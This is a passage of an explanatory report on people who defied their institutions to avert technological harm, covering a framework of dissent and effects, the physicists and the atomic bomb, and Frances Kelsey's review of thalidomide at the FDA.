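# People who defied their institutions to prevent technological catastrophe, and what made them effective

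## What counts as defying an institution, and as preventing a catastrophe

One person or a small group has sometimes prevented a technological disaster, or reduced its harm, by acting against an institution's interests. Frances Kelsey, a medical reviewer at the United States Food and Drug Administration, withheld approval of the sedative thalidomide in the early 1960s despite pressure from the company that wanted to sell it. In other cases, insiders gave warning but the disaster still happened. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets argued against launching *Challenger*, but their managers overruled them. Since 2023, some researchers at artificial intelligence companies have resigned or spoken publicly over dangers they see in their employers' work.

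The people who see a technical danger first usually work for the organisation that would have to pay for stopping. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which protects people who report breaches of EU law, those who work for an organisation are "often the first to know" about threats to the public that arise there, but fear of retaliation often keeps them quiet. For example, the businesses that make and distribute unsafe products hold most of the evidence about them. Insiders have test data that outsiders rarely see, but their salaries and deadlines make it harder for them to object.

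A technological catastrophe here means grave and largely irreversible harm that a technology does to people. The technology may fail, as a collapsing bridge does. It may have an effect its makers did not foresee, as a drug can, or it may work exactly as designed, as a nuclear weapon would. The harm can range in scale from a faulty radiotherapy machine injuring patients one at a time to a mistaken nuclear launch killing millions.

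### Incentives without orders

An institutional incentive is any reward or penalty by which an organisation steers its members, including through money, schedule, career, legal liability or loyalty. It can work without anyone giving an order. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) traces how firms come to penalise caution without anyone intending it. In its main example, managers who are behind target press staff for six more productive hours per person per week. The staff find two of those hours by working harder and four by cutting training, maintenance and improvement. Output immediately rises by the full six hours' work. The managers cannot see the shortcuts, so they overestimate the effect of their pressure by as much as a factor of three and press again. The damage from neglected maintenance appears months or years later, when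 it looks like the result of someone's laziness.

Engineers in these firms learned to hide defects. Repenning and Sterman found that engineers at one firm called the weekly progress review the "liars' club" because each participant overstated the progress of their own subsystem and hoped that someone else's defect would come out first. An engineer who reported a defect in that meeting would be acting against every incentive there without breaking a rule or disobeying anyone. In this report, defying an institution means acting against its incentives, which often involves no disobedience.

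It also follows that holding back counts as defiance only if the person had a real incentive to go ahead. Without one, it shows caution, perhaps, but not defiance. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, an AI Impacts review of geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, observes that regulators take the blame for approving a harmful product but seldom for refusing a good one. Refusal can therefore be safe for an official and ruinous for an engineer at the manufacturer. The technologies in the review were worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more, but it concedes that it is unclear who could have captured that value. Covid vaccines two months earlier would have saved many lives without necessarily earning Pfizer or Moderna much more.

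### Four forms of dissent

A dissenter is a person who opposes a course of action that their institution favours. The standard vocabulary for what dissenters do comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* asked how customers and members respond when a firm or organisation gets worse. Hirschman (2008), in *Exit and voice*, later defined exit as withdrawal from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as the attempt to improve it through communication. In the original scheme, exit was easy unless the person felt loyalty, while voice took time, effort and sometimes money. Loyalty mattered because it made people stay long enough to complain. Exit could also reduce voice, since each departure relieved some of the pressure that would otherwise have gone into complaint.

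Leaving has different consequences for an employee who has found a danger. The employee loses a salary and also access to the data and to the meetings where people make decisions. Exit and voice do not exclude each other, as Hirschman wrote in a later summary. An employee can argue for a year, resign, and keep arguing from outside.

Voice covers acts that differ a good deal in how they work, so it helps to divide it. Together with exit this gives four forms of dissent:

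- A veto is the use of recognised authority to stop or delay an action by withholding consent.
- Internal objection is dissent addressed to colleagues or superiors inside the institution.
- Exit is leaving an institution or project in protest, silently or in public.
- Whistleblowing is a current or former member's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it.

Suppose a company has built a tank for liquefied gas and plans to fill it on Monday. On Friday, a metallurgist on its staff finds that samples of the weld crack at the temperature of the gas. If the company's procedures require her signature and she withholds it, she is using a veto, and the tank stays empty until she signs or someone removes her authority. If she has no such authority and sends her results to the plant director, she is making an internal objection, and the director can still fill the tank. If she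 resigns, she is using exit, but resigning silently does nothing to fix the tank and leaves the company with fewer people who understand the weld. If she sends her results to the government safety inspectorate, before or after leaving, she is blowing the whistle. Whether that stops the company from filling the tank depends on whether the inspectors can understand the results and act before Monday.

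The last definition adapts one from 1985 that most later research has used. Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* defines whistleblowing as current or former members of an organisation disclosing illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control to people or organisations that may be able to act. Under this definition, whistleblowers lack the authority to stop the practice, which distinguishes whistleblowing from a veto. Internal auditors can be hard to classify because they may have an official duty to report wrongdoing and still face unofficial pressure to say nothing. The paper cites a Defense Department auditor who alleged that his superiors transferred him against his will after he reported a contractor's pricing of aircraft parts.

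Two boundaries in that definition need adjusting for technical dangers. Near and Miceli exclude members who merely want to improve a legitimate activity that they dislike. But a lawful, approved design can still kill people, and an engineer who reveals the danger belongs with the whistleblowers, so the definition above includes danger as well as wrongdoing. Scholars have long disagreed about the second boundary. Some count only disclosures that leave the organisation, and others count any complaint that goes around the chain of command. Near and Miceli included both because nobody had yet shown how much the two processes differed. For comparing cases, it is more useful to count only disclosures that leave the organisation and to class appeals within it as internal objection, because a letter to the inspectorate, unlike a memo to the director, lets someone outside the organisation decide what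 to do.

### Four grades of effect

The effect of a dissenter's act is graded in one of four ways. Suppose a metallurgist warns in a memo that a tank's weld could fail. The harm is averted if the company repairs the weld and the tank never bursts. The harm is reduced if the company fills the tank only halfway, or moves people out of the nearby houses, and fewer die. The rules change afterwards if the tank bursts, investigators find the memo, and a new code requires tests at low temperature. In the fourth grade, nothing changes. The grades describe results and are not a judgment of the dissenter, since the same memo could lead to any of the four.

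"Averted" is the hardest of these to establish because it depends on what would have happened if the dissenter had not acted. It must be true both that the institution would have gone ahead without the objection and that harm would have followed. In the example, a second inspector might have caught the weld on Sunday, or the tank might have held, because small laboratory samples can crack under stresses that the real weld never undergoes. Schedules and signed orders can sometimes show that an institution was about to proceed. Showing that harm would have followed takes a comparison, such as a country where the same drug went on sale, an identical machine that stayed in service, or a later test that breaks the part.

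Where no comparison exists, most outcomes look the same from outside:

| | The institution heeds the warning | The institution ignores the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Harm would have followed | No accident, and few people learn why | An accident, then an inquiry that collects the warnings |
| No harm would have followed | No accident, and a delay that bought nothing | No accident, and people forget the warning |

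Three of the table's four cells contain no accident. Only an ignored warning about a real danger reliably leaves extensive records, because an inquiry searches for old memos. The table also oversimplifies, since most technical dangers are matters of probability. If a launch has a 1 in 20 chance of failing, an engineer who objects is right about the risk, but the launch will still succeed 19 times in 20.

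Only some cases of dissent, such as famous successes, are available for study, and this selection bias distorts the picture in two ways. Quiet successes drop out of the record, which makes dissent look less effective than it is. False alarms also drop out, which makes dissenters look more reliable than they are. Nobody knows the size of either gap, and the systematic record is thin. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a catalogue last edited in October 2023, lists three investigated cases in which concern about distant or ethical harms overcame a strong incentive. It also lists eleven plausible but uninvestigated cases, including chlorofluorocarbons and the genetic engineering of humans.

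Prevention earns little credit for the same reason that it leaves few records. The title of Repenning and Sterman's paper, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, quotes an engineer at a car company, and a project leader they interviewed said he was promoted for rescuing troubled programmes at the last minute. Elections seem to work similarly. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared American disaster spending with election returns and found that voters reward the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparedness before one. Yet they estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevents about 15 dollars of later damage.

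Voters may still care about prevention. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, describes voters as more interested in preparedness than legislators typically assume. Both findings can be true, because a voter can value prevention in general and still have no way to tell which project or official prevented anything.

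### Six questions to ask of each case

With so many cases missing, a count of successes and failures would mean little. We can learn more by examining the well-documented cases closely and asking why one warning stopped a project while another changed nothing. That comparison relies mainly on six questions.

1. What authority did the dissenter have? A veto works without persuading anybody. Everyone else needs some informal source of power, and Near and Miceli suggest that one such source is being hard to replace: if an organisation depends little on a whistleblower, discrediting the charge may be its cheapest response.

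2. Who bore the burden of proof? The burden of proof lies with the side that must make its case, and that loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The metallurgist's cracked samples suggest that the weld is unsafe without proving it. If the company has to show that the tank is safe, those samples keep it empty. If she has to show that it is unsafe, the company fills it on Monday with the same samples on the director's desk.

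3. What evidence could the dissenter show? Evidence affects whether people speak at all. Miceli and Near (1985), in *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, analysed questionnaires from nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations. Those who had observed wrongdoing were likelier to report it if it was serious and their evidence was convincing. Whether that evidence then moves a manager is a separate matter, and a result that alarms a specialist can mean nothing to the person with the power to decide.

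4. Who stood with the dissenter? A superior, a professional body or a second engineer with the same numbers makes it harder to treat a warning as one person's temperament.

5. How much time was there, and could anyone reverse the act? A company can fill a tank a week late, but it cannot take back an explosion. European law makes room for this difference. As eucrim, a journal of European criminal law, sets out, the EU directive protects people who go public after their reports brought no appropriate action in time. It also protects people who go public without that wait if they reasonably believe that the danger is imminent or manifest, for instance because of a risk of irreversible damage.

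6. What did it cost the dissenter? Retaliation is the punishment of a person for having dissented or reported. Near and Miceli treat it as a decision separate from whether to halt the disputed activity, so a dissenter can win the argument and lose the job. They also cite a 1981 survey of American federal employees on what would weigh most in a decision to report. About 80% of respondents put effectiveness among the two most important considerations, and about 40% put protection from retaliation there. Respondents therefore named effectiveness about twice as often as protection, though these are answers to a questionnaire, and people may behave differently when the job at risk is their own.

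## Physicists and the atomic bomb, 1939–1945

Between 1939 and 1945, a few of the physicists whose work led to the atomic bomb tried to prevent the disasters they feared it would cause. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, tried to keep key results from Germany by persuading colleagues not to publish them. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the American bomb project in 1944. In the summer of 1945, scientists in Chicago asked the United States government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. Of these efforts, only Szilard's partly succeeded during the war, and historians disagree about how much that mattered.

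Szilard had no job in early 1939, so he had no employer to defy. He was acting against the incentives of his profession, in which physicists gained reputation and funding by publishing first.

### Neutrons and graphite

A chain reaction begins when a neutron, an uncharged particle, strikes a uranium nucleus and splits it. This splitting, or fission, releases energy and a few more neutrons. Physicists use *k* for the average number of these neutrons that go on to split another nucleus. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, runs steadily at exactly 1, as in a reactor, and grows above 1. If *k* were 2, the number of fissions would double at each step. After eighty doublings, a single fission would have led to about 10²⁴ fissions, roughly the number of nuclei in half a kilogram of uranium.

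The number of neutrons that each fission releases mattered a great deal because many neutrons escape from the uranium or enter nuclei that absorb them without splitting. An average of two would make a chain reaction barely possible, while three or four would make it likely. The true figure is about 2.5.

Graphite mattered because neutrons leave a fission too fast to split many more nuclei in natural uranium. A reactor therefore needs a moderator, a material whose light atoms slow the neutrons by collision without absorbing them. The practical choices were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains the rare hydrogen isotope deuterium. A reactor using either one could turn natural uranium into plutonium for a bomb.

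Carbon absorbs very few neutrons, but boron, a common impurity in graphite, absorbs a great many. Physicists express the likelihood of absorption as an area, called the absorption cross section, in units called barns. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) gives 0.0032 barns for carbon and 767 for boron. At those values, four boron atoms absorb about as many neutrons as a million carbon atoms.

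### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, when nobody knew of an element that could sustain one. He patented the idea and, according to historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists were cool to the proposal. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind, and suspected he wanted the patent for the money.

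Leo Szilard heard about uranium fission in New York in January 1939. When he raised the need for secrecy, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that the reaction would happen and taking precautions.

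On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose team he believed was working on fission, that he might send a cable about withholding results. Two days later, Fermi also wrote to Joliot and described his own fission research but did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks. Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

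The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per fission. They finished their papers on 15 March, the day German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and sent them to the *Physical Review* the next day. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to abide by the majority and asked the journal to delay publication.

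The physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban, an old friend, with a plan that he and Szilard had drafted. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual to establish who had made each discovery first, but the editors would delay printing. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Physicists would give up less by keeping quiet under this arrangement, and the plan quickly won support. Two prominent British physicists backed it, a rival group in Washington promised to withhold future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined in. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such a secret from military experts but went along.

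Joliot refused to join the pact to withhold publication. He believed in open science, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, the French might lose the funding they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany whatever anyone promised. An American news agency had made matters worse by wrongly reporting that the Washington group had announced the French result first. The Washington physicists had seen only delayed neutrons, which appear seconds after fission and are too few to sustain a chain reaction. Weart thinks the French might have found the scheme more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them about it.

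On 22 April 1939, Joliot's team published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Officially supported research followed in both countries. Joliot may have been right that secrecy would not have lasted, since several laboratories could eventually have counted the neutrons. But withholding the estimate might have delayed those letters at a time when war was less than five months away.

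American journals kept printing fission research after the war began, although scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing theirs. Szilard wanted the United States to build a bomb before Germany did, and he and Albert Einstein had alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility. Szilard hoped the resulting government committee would also deal with secrecy. He even proposed extra pay for young physicists who held back papers, since they would be giving up a chance to make their names. The committee did nothing about secrecy. In April 1940, an admiral observing one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

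Szilard had already begun withholding his own work. In February he had asked the *Physical Review* to delay a paper in which he calculated that a reactor would probably work. He later persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back his doctoral thesis. That spring, Anderson and Fermi measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found the number small enough for graphite to serve as a moderator. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure. George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, then made the same request, and Fermi complied. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton also agreed to delay a paper, in which he predicted that neutrons would turn common uranium into a new fissionable element, now known as plutonium.

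These individual favours left gaps. On 15 June 1940, the *Physical Review* printed a paper by two Berkeley physicists who had carried out the first step towards Turner's element without seeing its connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had learned of the problem from Szilard and his friend Eugene Wigner. By then he was writing to journal editors to propose that they send doubtful papers to a committee of physicists, who would decide whether to print them. Breit expected the withheld papers to be published eventually, with their original dates.

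The editors agreed. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official history, describes the arrangement as very successful and purely voluntary. German troops were overrunning France when Breit sent his letters. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. Biologists later paused some of their own experiments during peacetime, in 1974.

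### Did the secrecy mislead Germany?

In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, and Bothe concluded that it would not work as a moderator. The German project relied on heavy water instead and never had enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's carbon figure might have changed the course of the war, because it would have shown the Germans that something was wrong with Bothe's. The physicist Werner Heisenberg blamed Bothe after the war, and the historian Richard Rhodes has said the measurement may have diverted the German programme.

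Park and colleagues disagree. They reconstructed the experiment, in which Bothe packed graphite bricks into a sphere around a neutron source and measured *L*, a length that indicates how far neutrons spread before something absorbs them. He then calculated the absorption cross section:

σₐ = 1 / (3*N*²σₛ*L*²)

Here *N* is the number of atoms in a given volume, and σₛ is the scattering cross section, which measures how likely a carbon atom is to deflect a neutron. Since σₛ is in the denominator, too low a value makes the absorption look too high. Bothe used 4 barns, and the modern figure is about 4.9. With *L* at about 36 centimetres, he got 9.2 millibarns (thousandths of a barn) for the graphite. He burned some of it to collect the impurities as ash, found that the ash accounted for 1.7 millibarns, and attributed the remaining 7.5 to carbon. Another German physicist had calculated that a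 reactor could not work above 7.8, so the result left almost no margin.

The correct scattering value lowers Bothe's figure for the graphite from 9.2 to about 7.7 millibarns. Most of the remaining error arose because boron escaped as vapour when he burned the sample, so he attributed its absorption to the carbon. Scientists did not fully understand this loss until the 1950s. Fermi burned an American graphite in the same month and also found in the ash less than half the absorption he expected. Szilard guessed that boron was evaporating, but a physicist at National Carbon, which had analysed the graphite for him, dismissed the idea on much the same grounds as Bothe.

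The Germans learned about the boron without seeing any American data. In April 1941, Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen reported finding it in Bothe's graphite, at about seven atoms per million. In February 1942, the German army's reviewers acknowledged the impurities but concluded that producing purer carbon was practically impossible.

They had good reason to think so, given the raw materials available. The purest graphite came from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining, and Germany's imports of it from America had ended in January 1940, before Anderson and Fermi had a figure to publish. The German steel industry was short of coke of any kind. The Americans succeeded largely because they found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. A test assembly of graphite made from it reached a *k* of 0.995 in May 1942, and in December Fermi achieved a self-sustaining reaction in Chicago.

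The withheld figure alone therefore probably did not decide Germany's choice of heavy water. If it had been published, though, the Germans could have learned in 1940, a year before Hanle's report, that purer graphite was worth looking for. Secrecy may also have affected research outside Germany, since Soviet, French and British physicists all passed over carbon at first.

Katja Grace's 2015 study of Szilard, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) commissioned to look for lessons about AI, reaches a similarly limited conclusion. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises the study as finding that his efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference because the Germans were far behind for unrelated reasons. Germany never built a bomb, but the evidence does not show that Szilard's secrecy prevented one.

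### Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos

Rotblat was working in Liverpool under the physicist James Chadwick when Germany invaded Poland in 1939. He had left his wife in Warsaw because she was too ill to travel. He joined the work on the bomb so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using one. In early 1944 he followed Chadwick to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where the Allies were designing the bomb.

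Rotblat first explained publicly why he had left the Manhattan Project in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985). In *Rotblat Account*, published by an American nuclear museum as a long extract from the essay, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviet Union was then an ally and was losing thousands of soldiers a day against Germany. Bohr also talked to Rotblat about the danger of a nuclear arms race. When Rotblat learned late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to leave.

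Joseph Rotblat probably left the Manhattan Project more because of the news that Germany had given up its bomb program than because of Groves's remark at dinner. He stayed for about eight months after hearing the remark. In a 1998 interview in the National Security Archive, he said he had kept working because the Germans might still have found a shortcut. The New York Review of Books published a similar account in 2005, based on emails with him.

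Security officials responded with a dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He easily refuted it, and the chief of intelligence conceded that it was worthless. But the officials threatened to arrest him if he told colleagues why he was leaving. He agreed to say he was worried about his wife, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

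The project continued after losing one experimental physicist, Rotblat. Other scientists at Los Alamos had also joined because of the German threat, so his reasons for leaving might have mattered to them. By his later account, the most common reason they stayed was curiosity about whether the theory would prove correct. Some hoped that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Nobody knows whether any of them would have followed him, because he was allowed to leave only if he kept his reasons from them.

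Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown doubts that conscience alone explains his departure. According to *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012), Brown argues that it was partly the result of a diplomatic dispute. French scientists on the project wanted to return to Paris and see Joliot, by then a known Communist. This alarmed Groves, and Chadwick could ease the dispute by removing non-British scientists from his team. Rotblat was still a Polish citizen. If Chadwick wanted him gone, leaving took less defiance than the usual story implies. Rotblat cautioned in 1985 that he had left out personal matters of some importance. *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025) still calls the departure "no less noble" for being complicated.

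Although the spying accusation against Rotblat was baseless, the United States did not let him back in until 1964, according to the Nuclear Museum. In Britain he moved into medical physics and became a public critic of nuclear weapons, with evidence he could use. After an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 covered a Japanese fishing boat in radioactive dust, a Japanese scientist told him what the dust contained. Rotblat worked out that most of the explosive energy had come from fission, so the bomb was far more powerful than he had told the public on television. His report became public despite official opposition.

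In 1955 Rotblat signed a manifesto by Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell that opposed nuclear war. Two years later he helped to start the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss arms control. Participants spoke only in a personal capacity. According to Physics World, this rule let them talk freely, and their discussions contributed to major arms control agreements. It is difficult to tell how much they contributed, because governments might have agreed to some of the same measures anyway. Rotblat and the Pugwash organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

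### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

By June 1945, Germany had surrendered and the first test of the bomb was weeks away. At the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, the physicist James Franck chaired a committee of seven, including Szilard, on the political consequences of the weapon. *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) recommended demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The committee argued that if the United States used the bomb on Japan without warning, it would lose the trust it needed to negotiate international control and would start an arms race. They did not expect secrecy to preserve the American lead for long.

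Franck took the report to Washington for Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, but could not see him and left it with his staff. Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago work, attached a note pointing out that the committee had not mentioned the lives that using the bomb might save. Stimson's advisory committee had already recommended on 1 June that the United States use the bomb on Japan without warning. Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, served as the advisory committee's scientific panel. On 16 June they reported that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

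In the final version of his petition, dated 17 July 1945, Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago asked President Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Even if Japan refused, they asked him to weigh his moral responsibilities before deciding.

Wigner took the petition to Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee. According to the Nuclear Museum, many people there signed it before the military halted it as a security risk, because it implied that the project had a usable bomb. At Los Alamos, Teller consulted Oppenheimer and then declined to circulate it. Lilli Hornig, a chemist there, thought the petition was a good idea but felt that the military had decided "well before" to use the bomb.

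To follow the secrecy rules, Szilard sent the signed petition through Compton and the army. Groves's office held it until 1 August, when it went to Stimson's office. Truman was still at the Potsdam conference in Germany, and the army had issued the order to bomb on 25 July. There is no sign that Truman saw the petition before the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August.

Franck and Szilard offered political predictions and a moral argument, neither of which gave officials a technical reason to stop. Physicists' calculations had already ruled out the gravest technical fear, that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, as AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* recounts. Delivering the two men's appeals earlier might not have helped, since the scientific panel considered a demonstration in June and rejected it.

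### Timing, control of information and rivals

Szilard asked for secrecy when it was easy to grant and to reverse. In early 1940 the United States had barely begun to fund fission research, and an editor could hold a paper for a year and then print it with its original date. By the summer of 1945 the government had spent about two billion dollars on the bomb and meant to use it against Japan, with which it was at war, so officials who accepted the Franck Report would have had to change a war plan.

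Control of information had also passed from the physicists to the army. In 1940 each author could withhold a result without anyone's permission, and a few editors handled nearly all the important American papers, so the physicists had something close to a veto. Once the army had control, Rotblat could withhold only his own labour. The Chicago scientists could not lawfully take their case to the public or count on reaching colleagues at other sites.

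Szilard's plan to withhold fission papers was weaker when it depended on rival laboratories. In 1939 they all had to trust one another, and Joliot's refusal was enough to defeat the agreement. By 1940 the war had stopped the European laboratories from publishing, so American physicists could restrict their own papers without fear that those competitors would publish first. Rotblat could leave the Manhattan Project without any such agreement. Franck's committee proposed a demonstration of the bomb, which also required no agreement among laboratories, but it could have prevented an arms race only if the Soviet Union had later accepted international control.

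The US government's interests also changed between 1940 and 1945. Secrecy in 1940 required the government to give up nothing and protected a weapon it might want. In 1945, the scientists were asking it to hold back a weapon it had already decided to use.

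## Frances Kelsey and thalidomide, 1960–1962

Unlike the Chicago physicists of 1945, Frances Kelsey had legal authority to hold up the thing she objected to. A physician and pharmacologist, she joined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in August 1960. A month later, her supervisors gave her one of her first assignments, the application to sell thalidomide. They chose it because she was new and they expected no trouble with a sleeping pill. She never approved the application, and the company withdrew it in March 1962. By then, doctors in Europe had linked the drug to thousands of children born with missing or shortened limbs.

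### The sixty-day rule

Under a 1938 law, a company had to file evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, and the FDA then had sixty days to object. If the agency did nothing, approval was automatic. In recollections the FDA later published, Kelsey said she understood that a drug had once been approved this way by oversight.

A reviewer could deny an application only if she could prove that the drug was unsafe, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, and Kelsey had no data that proved it. But a reviewer could tell the company that its application was incomplete and list the gaps. The company then had to resubmit, and a new sixty-day period began. A chemist, a pharmacologist and a medical officer examined each application, and any one of them could hold it up.

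Automatic approval favoured the company, but Kelsey could keep a drug off the market by finding its application incomplete. She only had to show that the evidence for the drug was poor.

### Merrell's application

Thalidomide had been on sale in West Germany since 1957. Its maker, Chemie Grünenthal, and other firms sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe, according to *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis*. Many women took it for morning sickness. The William S. Merrell company of Cincinnati wanted to sell it in the United States. Kelsey later guessed that Merrell had grown careless because the drug's success abroad made approval look like a formality.

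All three reviewers found problems. Lee Geismar, the chemist, read German and caught mistakes in Merrell's translations of the original studies. Jiro Oyama, the pharmacologist, asked how much of the drug the test animals had absorbed. The animals had survived large doses, but that was weak evidence of safety if most of the drug never entered their blood. Kelsey reviewed the human studies, about thirty doctors' reports, and found that they did not support the company's claims. Many were closer to testimonials than to research.

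As a reviewer for the American Medical Association's journal in the early 1950s, Kelsey had kept an informal list of authors who repeatedly submitted poor papers. At the FDA, she found many of the same names on the clinical studies in drug applications.

None of these first objections showed that thalidomide had harmed anyone. In early 1961, Kelsey came across a letter in a late-arriving issue of the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor named Leslie Florence, whose patients had taken thalidomide for eight months to two years. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* lists their symptoms: abnormal sensations in the feet and later the hands, cold extremities, cramps at night and occasional unsteadiness. These were signs of peripheral neuritis, or damage to the nerves of the limbs, which Kelsey did not expect from a simple sleeping pill.

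Joseph Murray, who handled the application for Merrell, said he had seen the letter at about the same time. He had not mentioned it in their phone calls. After a trip to Europe, he told the FDA that the effect was not particularly serious and might come from a poor diet. Kelsey asked for documentation and had Merrell question its American investigators, who found several more cases.

The nerve damage in adults who had taken the drug for months led Kelsey to ask whether it could also harm a fetus, which might be exposed for up to nine months. Other drugs had recently made FDA staff worry about this risk. The antibiotic chloramphenicol was especially toxic to very small babies because their livers could not break it down, and hormones given to prevent miscarriage had masculinised some baby girls. Kelsey had also worked on quinine and embryos earlier in her career. She was not thinking specifically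 of missing arms and legs when she raised the question.

Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy and was unwilling to do more, but it agreed to put warnings about pregnancy and nerve damage on the label. Kelsey recalled that the company "never quite satisfied our demands", so approval may have been fairly close by the autumn of 1961. The warnings might have protected some women, but the critical period is the first three months, when many do not yet know they are pregnant.

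### Pressure from the company

Merrell's staff "were writing letters and telephoning", Kelsey told an interviewer quoted in her Los Angeles Times obituary (2015). Murray also met with her and her supervisor, Ralph Smith. The company had hoped to start selling thalidomide in time for Christmas 1960, the best season for sedatives, and by late 1961 it was about to miss a second Christmas. It argued that the drug would save lives because, unlike barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills, it could not be used for suicide. Kelsey thought this argument had some truth but did not outweigh what nobody knew about the drug.

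In May 1961 Kelsey wrote to Murray that Merrell had apparently known about the nerve damage without disclosing it forthrightly. He considered the letter slightly libellous. In September, Merrell brought its clinical investigators to a conference with the FDA, and she found it an ordeal to face outside experts who thought the agency obstructive. Their criticism stopped when someone asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, because there were no data. Murray answered that any problem would already have appeared in such a widely used drug.

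### The birth defects, and the tablets already in America

On 29 November 1961, Grünenthal told Merrell that it was withdrawing thalidomide from sale in Germany because of reports of birth defects. Murray telephoned Kelsey the next day. She later admitted that she was "very surprised".

Her veto covered sales, but the 1938 law let companies send unapproved drugs to doctors for testing with almost no supervision. Merrell used this exemption to promote the drug. Its salesmen told doctors that approval was near, and some doctors heard that they did not need to keep careful records. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* reports that in December 1961 the company sent warnings to only 37 of the more than 1,200 American doctors who had received tablets. Merrell had named those 37 in its application, and Kelsey assumed that no other doctors had received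 the drug.

The FDA learned otherwise in April 1962, when Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist who had just spent six weeks investigating in Germany, showed Kelsey photographs and case histories. When doctors had carefully traced the histories of mothers of affected children, they found that most had taken thalidomide. Children of American servicemen in Germany seemed unaffected, and US army hospitals there did not use the drug. The FDA then asked Merrell for the names of every doctor who had received the drug. In July, almost eight months after Murray's call, the company reported that it had completed a recall.

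Confusion about the American tablets may also have delayed the discovery in Germany that thalidomide caused deformities. H. Weicker, who was investigating the German cases, suspected the drug and asked American medical centres whether they had also seen an increase. Only one had, in Cincinnati, where Merrell was based. Weicker believed that thalidomide was on general sale in the United States, so the lack of cases elsewhere seemed to be evidence against his suspicion.

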